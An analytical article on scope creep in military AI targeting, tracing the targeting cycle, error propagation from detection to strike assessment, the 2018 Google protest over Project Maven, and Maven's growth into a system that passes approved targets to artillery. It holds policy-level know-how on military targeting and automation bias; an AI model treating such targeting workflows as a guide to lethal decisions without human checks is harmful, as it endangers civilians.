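# Scope creep in military intelligence and targeting tasks delegated to AI

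## The targeting process and the tasks given to AI

Scope creep in military artificial intelligence (AI) is the gradual expansion of what a system does, where armed forces use it, or how much staff rely on its output, beyond the task that first justified it. The term could apply to any software, but the consequences are gravest in targeting, which means deciding which people and objects to attack and how. Armed forces first gave AI narrow targeting tasks, such as labelling objects in drone video. Some of the same systems now help staff rank targets and choose weapons. Whether a task has expanded, and whether the expansion matters, depends on its place in a long chain of staff work.

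### How a target comes about

Published military doctrines divide targeting in different ways. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) condense several of them into a four-phase cycle. Commanders set the objectives; staff identify targets, draw up target lists and choose means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess its effects. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff use more phases, including separate ones for analysing capabilities and for the commander's decision. In practice the phases overlap and earlier ones may be repeated, so a decision to use force may originate well before anyone is in a position to fire.

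*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, describes a 72-hour US planning cycle for air operations. Staff spend the first 12 hours on objectives and guidance, then about 24 hours developing and nominating targets to produce a single prioritised list. Matching weapons and aircraft to those targets takes about 30 hours, with some overlap between stages. Staff then take six hours to prepare the detailed orders, which go out 12 hours before the day of flying begins. This is deliberate targeting, used for targets known well in advance. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up unexpectedly, through a shorter process that begins with finding, fixing and tracking the target. Only a few aircraft stand ready for it.

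Intelligence analysis formally ends at nomination, which is a proposal that a particular object or person be considered for attack. Before that, analysts try to establish what is there and what it is doing. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* lists the steps from that point as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritisation. However, an older manual, the U.S. Army's *FM 6-20-10*, puts the intelligence, operations, plans and fire support cells on one targeting team, so the same analyst may do both intelligence analysis and targeting work in one shift.

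Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, point out in a note that a system for processing intelligence and a system for nominating targets may be equally inaccurate and make the same mistakes. They differ in what their output is for. A tool can therefore move from intelligence into targeting without any change to its code, once somebody starts to treat its output as a nomination.

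### One vehicle, eight tasks

Suppose a drone films a pickup truck on a track outside a village. Getting from that video to the final report on a strike involves eight tasks, and AI can do part of each.

Detection comes first. A computer vision model, which is AI that finds and classifies objects in images, draws a box around the truck. It may also raise a false alarm by drawing a box around a shed, which is then passed on for classification. A miss is harder to correct. If the model fails to mark a minibus parked behind the truck, and the analyst looks only at the boxes, nobody later in the process has any reason to ask about the minibus.

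The model then classifies the truck, for example as a civilian pickup or a rocket launcher. A farmer's load of irrigation pipe might lead it to choose the launcher. The label affects the steps that follow, because an analyst who receives "rocket launcher" will look for an armed group nearby rather than a farm. If the label is passed on without its confidence score, the next person cannot see that the model rated one classification only slightly more likely than the other.

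Linking the truck to a group draws on other data, such as phone locations, intercepted calls and earlier stops. Blanchard and Bruun describe software that flags a person as a potential target when their recorded daily movements correlate with those of existing suspects. Such a correlation cannot distinguish a driver who brings fighters ammunition from one who sells them bread. A mistaken link also tends to stay in the files, where it may serve as corroboration against the next vehicle that stops at the same house.

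The next step is nomination, which puts a target on a ranked list. Before this step, a mistake produces a wrong entry on a map, but a mistaken nomination sets staff to work on an attack. Rank also matters because the air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, and a truck near the top of the list will get attention and aircraft that one near the bottom never gets.

Validation is the check that the truck is what staff think it is and that they may lawfully attack it. In NATO, this includes comparing the target with the no-strike list of protected entities. Germany, in a reservation to NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016), stresses that an entry on that list may rest on policy and not only on law. Validation can catch errors from the earlier steps only if the validator has evidence that did not come from those steps. An officer who reopens the same clip, with the box and label already drawn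 on it, is mostly checking that the software produced them. A wrong approval here does more damage than a wrong label because the people who handle the later steps will treat the truck's identity as settled. The approval may also be out of date by the time of the strike. In the same doctrine, Italy maintains that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during mission execution.

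Staff then match a weapon to the target, a step the US military calls weaponeering. The choice depends on the kind of target and the damage wanted. In Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's example, planners may want to make a building unusable temporarily, make it unusable permanently, or destroy its contents. If the truck is labelled "armoured vehicle", they may well pick a heavier warhead than a pickup needs, and the estimate of civilian harm is then based on the larger blast.

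That estimate carries forward nearly every earlier error. It leaves out the minibus that the model missed, and it leaves out the driver if a false link has caused him to be counted as a fighter. The commander then weighs the strike against a number that is too low and has no way to tell. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, give an illustrative case in which haste adds to the problem. The target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The one munition available has a larger blast radius, so the system has to produce a new estimate while the target is getting away.

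The last step in the targeting cycle is assessing the strike. If the video shows a burnt-out truck, the analyst records a hit, but the wreck seldom shows whether it was the right truck. Mission reports feed the next target list, so if the truck was wrongly linked to a target, a report that records only physical damage will carry that error into the next round as a success.

If detection, classification and linking were each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Real errors are not independent, because the analyst who makes the link starts from the classification label. Validators who rely on that same label remove none of the error, however many of them sign off.

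### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of the AI in this chain is in decision support systems, which are computer tools that supply information to people who make decisions. Blanchard and Bruun note that these systems may describe a situation (by filtering and flagging data), forecast events such as troop movements, or recommend something, such as a target or a course of action. A person formally makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Such a system need not contain any AI, and some writers include landmines in the category.

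Autonomous weapons operate only in the execution phase of the targeting cycle. Militaries can use decision support at almost any stage, although Blanchard and Bruun thought in June 2025 that its use for setting overall objectives was still more an aspiration than a fact. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies the pickup as a launcher will attack unless something stops it, but the same error by a decision support system harms the driver only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

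How much protection a human operator provides depends on how the system is set up. The American Patriot air defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself, so whether it counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the setting. The Maven Smart System, the Palantir-built platform that grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, is a decision support system, but Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that once a human approves, it automatically sends the target information and fire orders to artillery units. That approval is therefore the main step between a recommendation and a fire order. Blanchard and Bruun warn that when operators approve passively, because of time pressure or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking), a decision support system effectively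 becomes an autonomous weapon.

Despite this overlap, governments have paid much more attention to autonomous weapons than to AI that advises on targeting. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, observe that the global debate has long focused on the "tail end" of targeting, where the weapon is, and that this focus has overshadowed other military uses of AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute it to policymakers' assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, accordingly covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not the systems that generate target recommendations. Nadibaidze and colleagues are similarly wary of the word "support" because it presupposes that the software helps the person who decides.

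A United Nations group of governmental experts, established in 2016, discusses autonomous weapons, but its mandate covers only that subject. In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun found no multilateral forum dedicated to AI that supports military decisions. Adding decision support to the group's agenda would not be simple, because the category ranges from target lists to spare parts, and the experts would have to choose a narrow part of it or cover all of it superficially. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of new weapons, but it is unclear whether this requirement extends to software that only informs their use. The International Committee of the Red Cross argues that the review should cover software that influences how forces use weapons.

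### Three forms of scope creep

The clearest case of scope creep is when a model is given another of the eight tasks. For example, a model that detected trucks now also links them to groups or proposes a weapon to use against them.

The task may instead stay the same while its application widens to new data, a new theatre or a new kind of target. An armed force might use a model trained on desert video to analyse video of forest, or use software for finding vehicles to find people. Blanchard and Bruun count among AI's known weaknesses its tendency to fail in tasks and environments it was not designed for. New kinds of target also have their own standards of evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01*, the US instruction on target development, has separate annexes for individuals, equipment, organisations and virtual targets.

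Heavier reliance is the hardest form of scope creep to see because the software, the task and the theatre stay the same. A validator who used to check a detected truck against a second source now just reads the software's label and signs off. Detection has in effect taken over part of validation without any document recording the change.

Each of these can come about through planned expansion or unplanned drift. In *Beyond Targeting*, for example, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a planned expansion of the Maven Smart System to resupplying artillery ammunition. They set out the four steps of the present process, the data each step would need, and the point at which a commander would review the draft order. People can challenge and test such a proposal before anyone depends on it.

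The same paper describes conditions in which drift is likely. Numerous US units are acquiring and trying out decision support tools "organically", which the paper considers good for rapid innovation but a challenge for coordination and control. It also describes a cycle in which more data makes the tools more useful, and more useful tools make staff want to add more data. These conditions make it less likely that anyone higher up has a full list of what the tools now do. They don't prove drift in any particular unit, where a commander may have approved every step.

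To tell the two apart, an investigator would need different evidence for each form.

| What widened | Signs of planned expansion | Signs of drift |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | An order, requirement or contract change that names the new task and predates its use | Logs or staff accounts that show the task in use before any such document |
| Application | New tests on the new data, terrain or kind of target | The old model running on new material without a fresh test |
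| Reliance | A written decision to shorten or drop a check, with reasons | Less time per check, or fewer rejections, under an unchanged written procedure |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Fewer rejections may mean that staff have stopped checking the software's outputs or that the software has improved, and only an audit of accepted outputs against independent evidence could show which. A missing document is also weak evidence, because much of the paperwork is secret. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that classification limits what they know about the systems in use.

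### Naming the system and the task

"AI in targeting" is arguably not a single subject. Wood and colleagues surveyed military uses of AI and concluded that the term covers tools with little in common. Clearview AI's face recognition raises concerns about false matches and bias related to people's appearance. Primer's software for Russian radio traffic hardly raises that kind of bias, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Wood and colleagues are much less worried about GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon search tool that uses a language model and mostly retrieves policy documents. A criticism of one of these systems may be irrelevant to another, and a rule written for "AI" in general risks being unworkable. They want writers to name the specific system and its purpose.

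The objection is sound, so any claim about scope creep has to specify the kind of AI and its task. "The army uses AI for targeting" could mean a vision model that detects trucks or a language model that drafts strike options, and evidence about the accuracy of one is almost no help in judging the other. A product name is often not specific enough. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines vision models, text analysis and a question-and-answer interface, so if a report attributes an error to "MetaConstellation", readers can't tell which part made it.

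Wood and colleagues say that, for reasons of length, they set aside the context in which forces use a system. This is a large omission for studying scope creep. If a description names the system and the task, readers can see when a task has been added, and they can see a new theatre if the writer mentions it. But "a vision model that classifies vehicles" describes the pickup's case equally well whether the validator spends ten minutes on the label or ten seconds. To show heavier reliance on the system, the description also has to include who checks the output, and against what.

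## The claim that AI only removes tedious work

Officials and contractors presented the new software as relief for overworked analysts, and seldom as something that would take over checks from staff. The earliest official version of this argument is in the memo that founded Project Maven, the Pentagon programme to bring machine learning into military intelligence. In that memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work told the new team to begin by automating or assisting the processing of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. He expected this to "reduce the human factors burden" of analysing full-motion video, which is continuous video from drones and other aircraft. Engineers use "human factors" for the limits that body and attention set on a job, such as fatigue. Relief was one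 of three benefits Work listed in the same sentence, along with more "actionable intelligence" and better military decisions. He also planned to take similar technology into other intelligence work if the first trials succeeded.

In Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission*, published a month after the memo, Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, whom Work put in charge, complained that analysts spent 80 per cent of their time on "mundane, administrative tasks associated with staring at full-motion video". An analyst who spotted something usually typed it into a spreadsheet by hand.

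Google, an early Maven contractor, made a narrower claim. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) revealed the company's role in March 2018 and quoted a spokesperson who said that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". *Google employees demand end to company's AI work with Defense Department* (Greig, 2018) quoted the company a month later, when staff were openly protesting, as saying it only meant "to save lives and save people from having to do highly tedious work". Google was claiming both that the analysts' work had been tedious and that the military would not use the results offensively, and evidence for either claim does not support the other.

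People were still making this argument in 2026. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a March 2026 interview with Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director and a retired Marine colonel. He said that before such tools "97 percent of the time was just to get the damn data together". In October 2026, the defence contractor Leidos promoted its mapping software in *AI in Geospatial Intelligence* as a way of "automating repetitive tasks" so that analysts could do the work that needs expertise.

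Shanahan's percentage refers to watching video and logging what was in it, and Cukor's refers to collecting data from systems that did not exchange data. Both men ran the project they were defending, and both figures sound like an experienced officer's impression rather than the result of a time study (Cukor said "like 3 percent" for the time left over).

### More video than people could watch

Even if the figures are only rough impressions, they describe a real problem. By Shanahan's account, reported in Aviation Today (2017), about 20 analysts working around the clock got through only 6 to 12 per cent of the footage from one aircraft sensor that films an area several kilometres across. If the work scales proportionally, covering all of that footage would take about 170 to 330 people. In Trajectory's *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude*, Shanahan ruled out hiring 1,000 more analysts as neither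 realistic nor feasible. At the same rate, 1,000 people would have covered three to six such sensors.

According to CSIS, some drones recorded around the clock during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and nobody reviewed the footage. Much of it would have been dull to review. Government Executive reported that about 60 per cent of the video was benign, recorded while the aircraft flew to or from the place of interest, and cloud blocked the camera in some of the rest. Teams of three searched the footage for activity. It is hard to justify having trained analysts spend their shifts looking at cloud, and Shanahan reported that the analysts were excited about handing the work over. He wanted to give them "time back to think".

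People also miss things in video that they do watch. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, retells an incident from a live US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. This is a single anecdote, and the early software was wrong in more than half of its detections, but the incident does show that the software should be compared with tired people rather than perfect ones.

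Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do twice as much work, "potentially three times as much", according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, a report of a conference in summer 2017. Even tripling the share of wide-area imagery that people looked at, from 6 to 12 per cent to 18 to 36 per cent, would leave most of it unseen. The software would have to select what was worth showing to anyone from the remainder, which goes beyond removing tedious work.

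### Four meanings of "routine"

Calling a task "tedious", "mundane", "administrative" or "repetitive" implies that it is routine and therefore safe to hand over to AI. But "routine" can mean at least four things, and each supports a different conclusion.

| Meaning | How to test it | What a pass would justify |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | The same person does it many times a shift | Relieving that person |
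| Easy to specify | Someone can write down beforehand what a correct result looks like | Trusting a test of the software |
| Low in consequence | A mistake costs little, or somebody catches it early | Light checking |
| Free of judgement | Any two competent people would produce the same result | Saying that no decision has passed to the software |

Shanahan's and Cukor's percentages are evidence about how repetitive the work is. They are irrelevant to the other three rows, even though the word "routine" reassures people mostly because of the last two.

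Some military office work meets all four criteria, or comes close. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, a September 2026 report on the Pentagon's AI chief, mentions a pilot in which AI drafts routine contract language. About 90 per cent of the terms in these agreements are standard, so the AI has a correct text to copy, and a contracting officer can read the draft before anyone signs it.

Mistakes could be dangerous even in Leidos's own example of tedious work. Its software traces features from old nautical charts into a digital format, which analysts used to do by hand, thousands of features at a time. The work is repetitive, needs little judgement, and can be checked against the original chart. But some of the features are submerged hazards, and a ship's navigator may rely on the new chart to avoid them. Leidos reports that analysts who reviewed the output found no errors. That might mean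 there were none, or that the reviewers had little reason to look hard.

Labelling objects in video is repetitive, but it is less routine than it looks. The first algorithms would look for 38 classes of object, according to the Pentagon's 2017 report, which gives testers something to measure. But somebody had to choose those classes, and an object outside them gets no label, however important it is. Most frames need no judgement, such as those showing a truck on an open road, but two competent analysts could easily disagree about a farmer's pipes under a tarpaulin. A wrong label hardly matters on a traffic map but can have serious consequences in a strike cell.

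Shanahan's phrase "administrative tasks" blurs this further because it covers both entering sightings in a spreadsheet and watching for them. The data entry is clerical, but Government Executive describes the analysts' job as watching for abnormal activity, which requires some idea of what is normal on a given street at a given hour.

Data fusion, which means combining records from different sources, also involves two jobs. One is gathering and copying the data. According to CSIS, analysts before the Maven Smart System consulted several disconnected systems, and even paper printouts from terminals in different places. Copying a coordinate from a printout is repetitive, easy to specify and free of judgement, though a swapped digit could move a strike to the wrong building. The other job is deciding which records belong together. If radar tracks a truck at 10:02 and a suspect's phone appears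 on the same road at 10:05, somebody has to infer that the phone is in the truck, and may be wrong. Cukor's account does not separate the two jobs. He said staff were "scraping together" data points and "making sense out of it", and he apparently counted only the remaining 3 per cent as analysis, though some of his 97 per cent may well have been judgement.

Kraus's review includes an older example of fusion. In 2011, US forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's data platform, which combined sources and showed that they had raided one location at least 20 times. That was a valuable analytical finding, not clerical work. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, described a hypothetical AI system that uses maintenance, supply and deployment records to work out which units will struggle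 over the next 60 days. "No single document contained that assessment," he said. Lee was worried about secrecy, but his example also applies to delegation, because the software would produce an assessment that no member of staff had made. In *Integrators at War*, an article about AI in decisions to go to war, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) make a similar distinction between spotting vehicles in an image, which they treat as a job for junior staff, and finding patterns in enemy movements or communications, which they treat as one for trained analysts.

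Summarising fails more of the tests than either of the previous tasks. During the Iran war, the US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built a tool that summarised State Department cables likely to affect its mission, such as those about overflight restrictions. Another tool took about 15 seconds to give the commander an account of the previous 24 hours, a job that had taken staff four to five hours. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports these details from a single interview with the command's own AI officer, and nobody has independently confirmed the time saved. A daily summary is repetitive by definition, but it is hard to specify, because nobody can list in advance everything that will matter tomorrow, and "likely to affect" is a judgement about relevance. Omissions are also hard to catch, because the commander can't question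 a missing cable unless he already knows about it.

### The objects a filter leaves out

The same problem arises with video, where missed objects are easier to count. Suppose that a day's footage contains 100 relevant objects and the filter finds 80. Analysts who see only flagged frames will never review the other 20.

Suppose the footage consists of 1,000 clips, 100 of which contain one relevant object each. The filter flags 80 of those 100, along with 80 empty clips, so half its flags are wrong, which is slightly better than Maven's early record. The filter's appeal is that analysts now watch 160 clips instead of 1,000. But 20 of the 840 clips they skip, or about one in 42, contain a relevant object. A supervisor who spot-checked a few skipped clips would probably find nothing and conclude that the filter was working well.

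Defenders of the filter can fairly reply that analysts detected nothing in the video they didn't watch. If analysts previously had time for 100 of the 1,000 clips and noticed everything in them, they would have found about ten objects on an average day. With the filter they find 80, so on these numbers the 20 misses are a poor reason to stop using it.

The reply holds only where the filter doesn't replace human viewing. Suppose a three-person team used to watch a feed continuously, such as the view of a house before a strike, and noticed 95 of every 100 objects. If the team now looks only at flagged frames, it finds at most 80, at least 15 fewer than before. The software and its error rate are the same in both cases. On paper, a mixed arrangement finds more than the filter alone. If analysts keep watching the 100 clips they had time for and the filter handles the other 900, the analysts find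 ten objects and the filter finds about 72, for a total of about 82. An armed force that adds the filter and then reassigns the analysts loses those extra finds and the means of noticing what the filter tends to miss.

The filter also misses the same kinds of thing each day, perhaps vehicles under trees or types that were rare in its training data, whereas a backlog leaves out whatever the last shift didn't get to, which is more or less arbitrary. An opponent who works out the filter's pattern can hide vehicles from it by parking them under trees.

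The filter may also change what staff believe about the leftover footage. Before, they knew that nobody had looked at it. Now the same clip is recorded as "no detections", and a planner in a hurry may take that as evidence that the street was empty. This would be scope creep through heavier reliance, because staff would be using a tool meant only for prioritising video to certify that an area was clear. The obvious safeguard is to have people watch a random sample of unflagged clips. In the example, a sample of one in ten would add 84 clips to the workload of 160, an increase of about half, and would turn up two missed objects on average. Commanders who adopted the filter to save time have an incentive to drop this check first.

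### The dispute at Google in 2018

Google's employees disputed the other half of the company's statement, the promise of non-offensive use. Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, had assured them that the technology would not "operate or fly drones" or launch weapons. In an open letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai, printed in full in IT-Online's *Google workers protest Pentagon deal* (2018), the employees accepted that this excluded a narrow set of direct applications. But they wrote that the customer was the military and that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". The roughly 3,100 signatories asked Google to cancel the project and adopt a policy of never building warfare technology.

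The letter objected on moral grounds to helping with military surveillance, with "potentially lethal outcomes", and that objection would stand even if the software never acquired another task. The letter also predicted that the task would expand beyond the limits Google had set. Greene's assurance didn't really address that prediction, because it concerned what the software would do, and a detection can contribute to a strike without the software flying or firing anything. CBS News' *Google Employees Demand Company Stop Work On U.S. Military Project* quotes a more careful statement from a company spokesperson, who said Google was working on "one part" of Maven that was "specifically scoped" for non-offensive purposes. Even so, limiting that part does not restrict what the people who receive its output can do with it.

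Google debated the matter on 11 April 2018, in three sessions on the same day so that offices in different regions could watch. Greene maintained that Maven was not using AI for offensive purposes. Meredith Whittaker, an AI researcher at Google and a leader of the protest, replied that it would be hard to draw a line between permitted and forbidden uses. Boing Boing's *Leaked memos reveal the deep divisions within Google over Pentagon contract* gives only a paraphrase of her argument, reproduced from a New York Times account based on employees who watched. Her point is easy to reconstruct for a vision model, since the same box around a truck can help a convoy avoid an ambush, warn a pilot that civilians are near, or begin a target nomination.

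A limit on how detections are used may be worth setting even if it is hard to define. A contract could forbid staff from passing detections to a strike cell, and logs could show whether they had obeyed. Someone outside the strike cell would have to read those logs, and Google had no such position. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018), Greene conceded that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology". She was writing about Google's cloud and AI business in general, but the protesters had said nearly the same about Maven.

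There were also doubts about whether the software was only for flagging images. Leaked documents described by The Intercept set out a plan for officials to "click on a building and see everything associated with it", including people and vehicles, which goes beyond detecting objects to linking them. According to the same report, executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, while internal documents showed that Google expected it to grow to $250 million.

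Work, who had signed the founding memo, rejected the protesters' moral case. In *Google versus the Pentagon*, he accuses the company of creating an "enormous moral hazard" by withdrawing, since the data might save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians from attack. A Google engineer who had opposed the contract told Manson that people always say the technology will save lives and "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks this objection is too hasty, because software could obviously save lives by spotting civilians whom people overlook, though he adds that the overall effect on civilian deaths is unclear. The two sides agree on much that matters for calling the work "routine", and Google's own statement had mentioned saving lives and tedious work in the same sentence. If an analyst's output could save 500 people, a mistake in it could lead to deaths, so the task is highly consequential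 whether or not it bores the analyst.

Google announced in June 2018 that it would honour the contract but not seek another. According to Kraus, its algorithms kept supporting Maven's work in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and the Maven team then continued using them while another company maintained them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020. This supports the protesters' concern about what happens "once it's delivered", at least about control, but it doesn't establish that anyone attacked a target because of a Google detection.

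The argument returned in 2026, when Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026). Close to 600 employees objected. According to The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they argued that Google cannot monitor what users do with its AI on networks that have no outside connection. Whittaker had said that the line was hard to draw, and these employees added that Google could not see who crossed it, wherever it was drawn.

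### The people who labelled the images

Building the filter also created tedious work, because a vision model learns from images that people have already labelled. In a Defense News article about the Google contract, Cebul cites the security analyst Greg Allen on the paradox that this phase of automation takes a lot of labour.

Google outsourced some of that labour. In October 2017, according to emails obtained by The Intercept, it sent raw aerial images to CrowdFlower, later renamed Figure Eight, whose website paid people around the world small sums for short online tasks. Sites of this kind pay as little as $1 an hour. The workers marked buildings, trees and other objects so that Google's software could learn to tell them apart. In 2018, Will Pleskow, an account executive at Figure Eight, confirmed the company's role and said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the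 military. He described this as normal, since most clients stay anonymous. The company supplied similar labels to developers of driverless cars.

The use of labellers with no military training seems to support the Pentagon's case, since telling a tree from a building probably takes little expertise. But the results improved during the first month as Google's engineers wrote better guidelines, which suggests that even this simple task was not easy to specify. A few months earlier, Cukor had called the cleaning and labelling of Maven's data "inherently governmental" and said that "sophisticated analysts and engineers" were doing it. He was describing work that included classified data, while Google's part used unclassified images, so the two accounts can both be right. Still, similar work was treated as a skilled government function in one place and as casual piecework in another.

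The anonymity also prevented workers from judging the consequences of their work. A worker drawing boxes around vehicles sees much the same screen whether the labels are for a driverless car or a drone programme, and cannot tell which careless label will matter. Juliet Schor, a sociologist at Boston College, told The Intercept that workers "absolutely should have the right to know what they are working on", especially where the purpose is morally or politically controversial. Google's engineers knew about Maven and could protest or resign. Pleskow said he was unaware of any discontent among Figure Eight's workers after the news about Maven came out, but most of them had no way of knowing whether they had worked on it.

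## How Project Maven's tasks grew from 2017 to 2026

Project Maven is the best-documented case of a military AI programme that took on new tasks. The Pentagon planned from the start to use the technology for more than drone video. In the Department of Defense memo that founded the project, dated 26 April 2017, Robert Work limited the "first task" to detecting objects in drone video for the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS). After successful trials, the team would prioritise "the integration of similar technologies into other defense intelligence mission areas".

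Robert Work put the project under the Under Secretary of Defense for Intelligence, with a steering group that included the Pentagon's lawyers, and asked for monthly reports. He did not define success or name anyone who would have to approve each new mission. He also told the team to consolidate existing AI initiatives in defence intelligence. From its first month, therefore, Maven was both a tool for watching video and a project meant to bring AI to the rest of military intelligence.

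The expansion clause covers only intelligence missions, though. It would include running the same kind of detection on radar images, but not choosing a missile for the pickup truck or sending the order to fire it, which are jobs for operations staff. By 2026 the Maven Smart System helped with both of these tasks. Work's memo is good evidence that the move to new sensors and theatres was planned, but the approvals for the later tasks have to be found elsewhere.

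Three months after the memo, Drew Cukor seemed to point the other way. He told a defence conference that "AI will not be selecting a target [in combat] … any time soon" and that it would "complement the human operator", according to C4ISRNet's *Targeting the future of the DoD's controversial Project Maven initiative*. The word "selecting" is loose. If software finds 50 possible targets and an officer picks one, the officer has selected it, even though the software determined the options. "Any time soon" also sets no date. Defense One (2017), reporting on the same talk, already expected the military to extend AI from computer vision to maintenance and acquisition.

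### More sensors and theatres

The first algorithms, trained to find the 38 classes of object, reached analysts in the Middle East in early December 2017 and processed video from the ScanEagle, a small drone. Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017) reported that after a few days the algorithms identified people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several software updates, this had risen to about 80 per cent. Kraus reports that the early software was wrong in more than half of its detections, so the two accounts probably describe different trials or count different things. The team had 12 people and planned to expand the project over the following year.

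The Pentagon had picked drone video partly because mistakes there seemed tolerable. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that month, the security analyst Gregory Allen wrote that leading AI experts had advised the department to find a narrow, data-rich problem in which lives weren't at stake and occasional failures wouldn't be disastrous (Allen, 2017). Allen, who later co-wrote the CSIS explainer on Maven, expected the technology to move next to drone video outside the campaign against ISIS, and later to radar, signals intelligence and documents. Satellite analysts had already started on their own version.

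Allen also saw that although counting cars in a video is a low-stakes job, the same video can help determine whether a person is taking part in hostilities and may therefore be attacked. Many of the later tasks would have failed the experts' test if the Pentagon had applied it again at each step.

In November 2017, the software ran on analysts' workstations, but Jack Shanahan, the project's director, wanted it to run on the aircraft themselves. Aviation Today quotes him as saying that the "end goal" was to have it "at the tactical edge on platforms and sensors". In 2020, the Army tested an early Maven Smart System alongside other software that processed sensor data on board and detected possible threats, according to *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* (Demarest, 2022).

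*How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, an article on Military.com, traces a similar move in the public contracts of VIGILANT, a smaller Air Force programme. The first contract, in 2016, covered only satellite images. A second, in February 2018, still concentrated on satellites but allowed for sensors on aircraft, and an update in September 2020 added a request for software small enough to run on the satellite or plane. Each change is named in a dated document, as planned expansion should be. The article also points out that if software on the aircraft sends back only its assessment, the person on the ground can approve it but may have no way to review the images behind it.

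A model can fail on new data even when its users have written permission to use that data. The same article cites Air Force Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, who described a target-recognition model trained on images of a missile from one angle. On images from a different angle, it was right 25 per cent of the time, but its confidence score was about 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data. He wasn't talking specifically about Maven, but if one of its models failed this way in a new theatre, an analyst couldn't tell from the confidence score.

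### From detection to a fire order

The next step came in 2020, when the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, then commanded by Gen. Michael Kurilla, received a directive to become "the Army's first AI-enabled corps" and began a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Gen. John Cogbill, an officer of the corps, told a 2024 conference that it "was initially just a fires exercise" (quoted in MeriTalk, 2024). Software searched images of a wide area for potential targets, and staff then passed these digitally to a unit that could shoot. Officials had justified the first task largely as relief for analysts, but Cogbill said the reason for this one was "shortening a kill chain", which means reducing the time between finding a target and hitting it.

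The software still found objects in images, as it had in 2017, but a detection now started the process of nominating a target. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes an exercise in which the corps used AI to detect training equipment in North Carolina and Nevada. Its staff sent targets to an artillery brigade, which fired live rounds, and to an air operations centre, after which a B-52 dropped live bombs. They also showed that they could complete the approval and review of sensitive targets within two hours. Scarlet Dragon had started as a tabletop exercise in the headquarters basement, according to the Department of War. In a later edition, a rocket artillery unit received targeting data through Maven while it practised deploying from a transport aircraft.

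An exercise is a sensible place to try a new task because no civilians are at risk and the organisers can know where the equipment is. Moving the result to a war zone is a separate expansion and needs its own justification. Kurilla went on to lead Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. C4ISRNet, citing Cogbill, reports that he introduced a way of commanding there that included elements of Maven. This was a deliberate choice by the responsible commander, but when a general brings a familiar tool to his next post, the approval is much looser than under the 2017 arrangement, which had a steering group and monthly reports.

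Meanwhile the Pentagon was dividing responsibility for the programme by type of data. From 2022, according to CSIS, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produced the computer vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its text functions. Demarest reports that the handover then stalled because Congress hadn't passed a full budget. A user who went from a detection to a fire order depended on both offices' work, so neither office could judge the whole sequence from its own part.

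### What a user of the Maven Smart System does

The system opens on a map and combines drone and satellite video, radar, signals intelligence, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the think tank CSIS, which cites Katrina Manson's book. Industry sources told CSIS that the number had since risen significantly.

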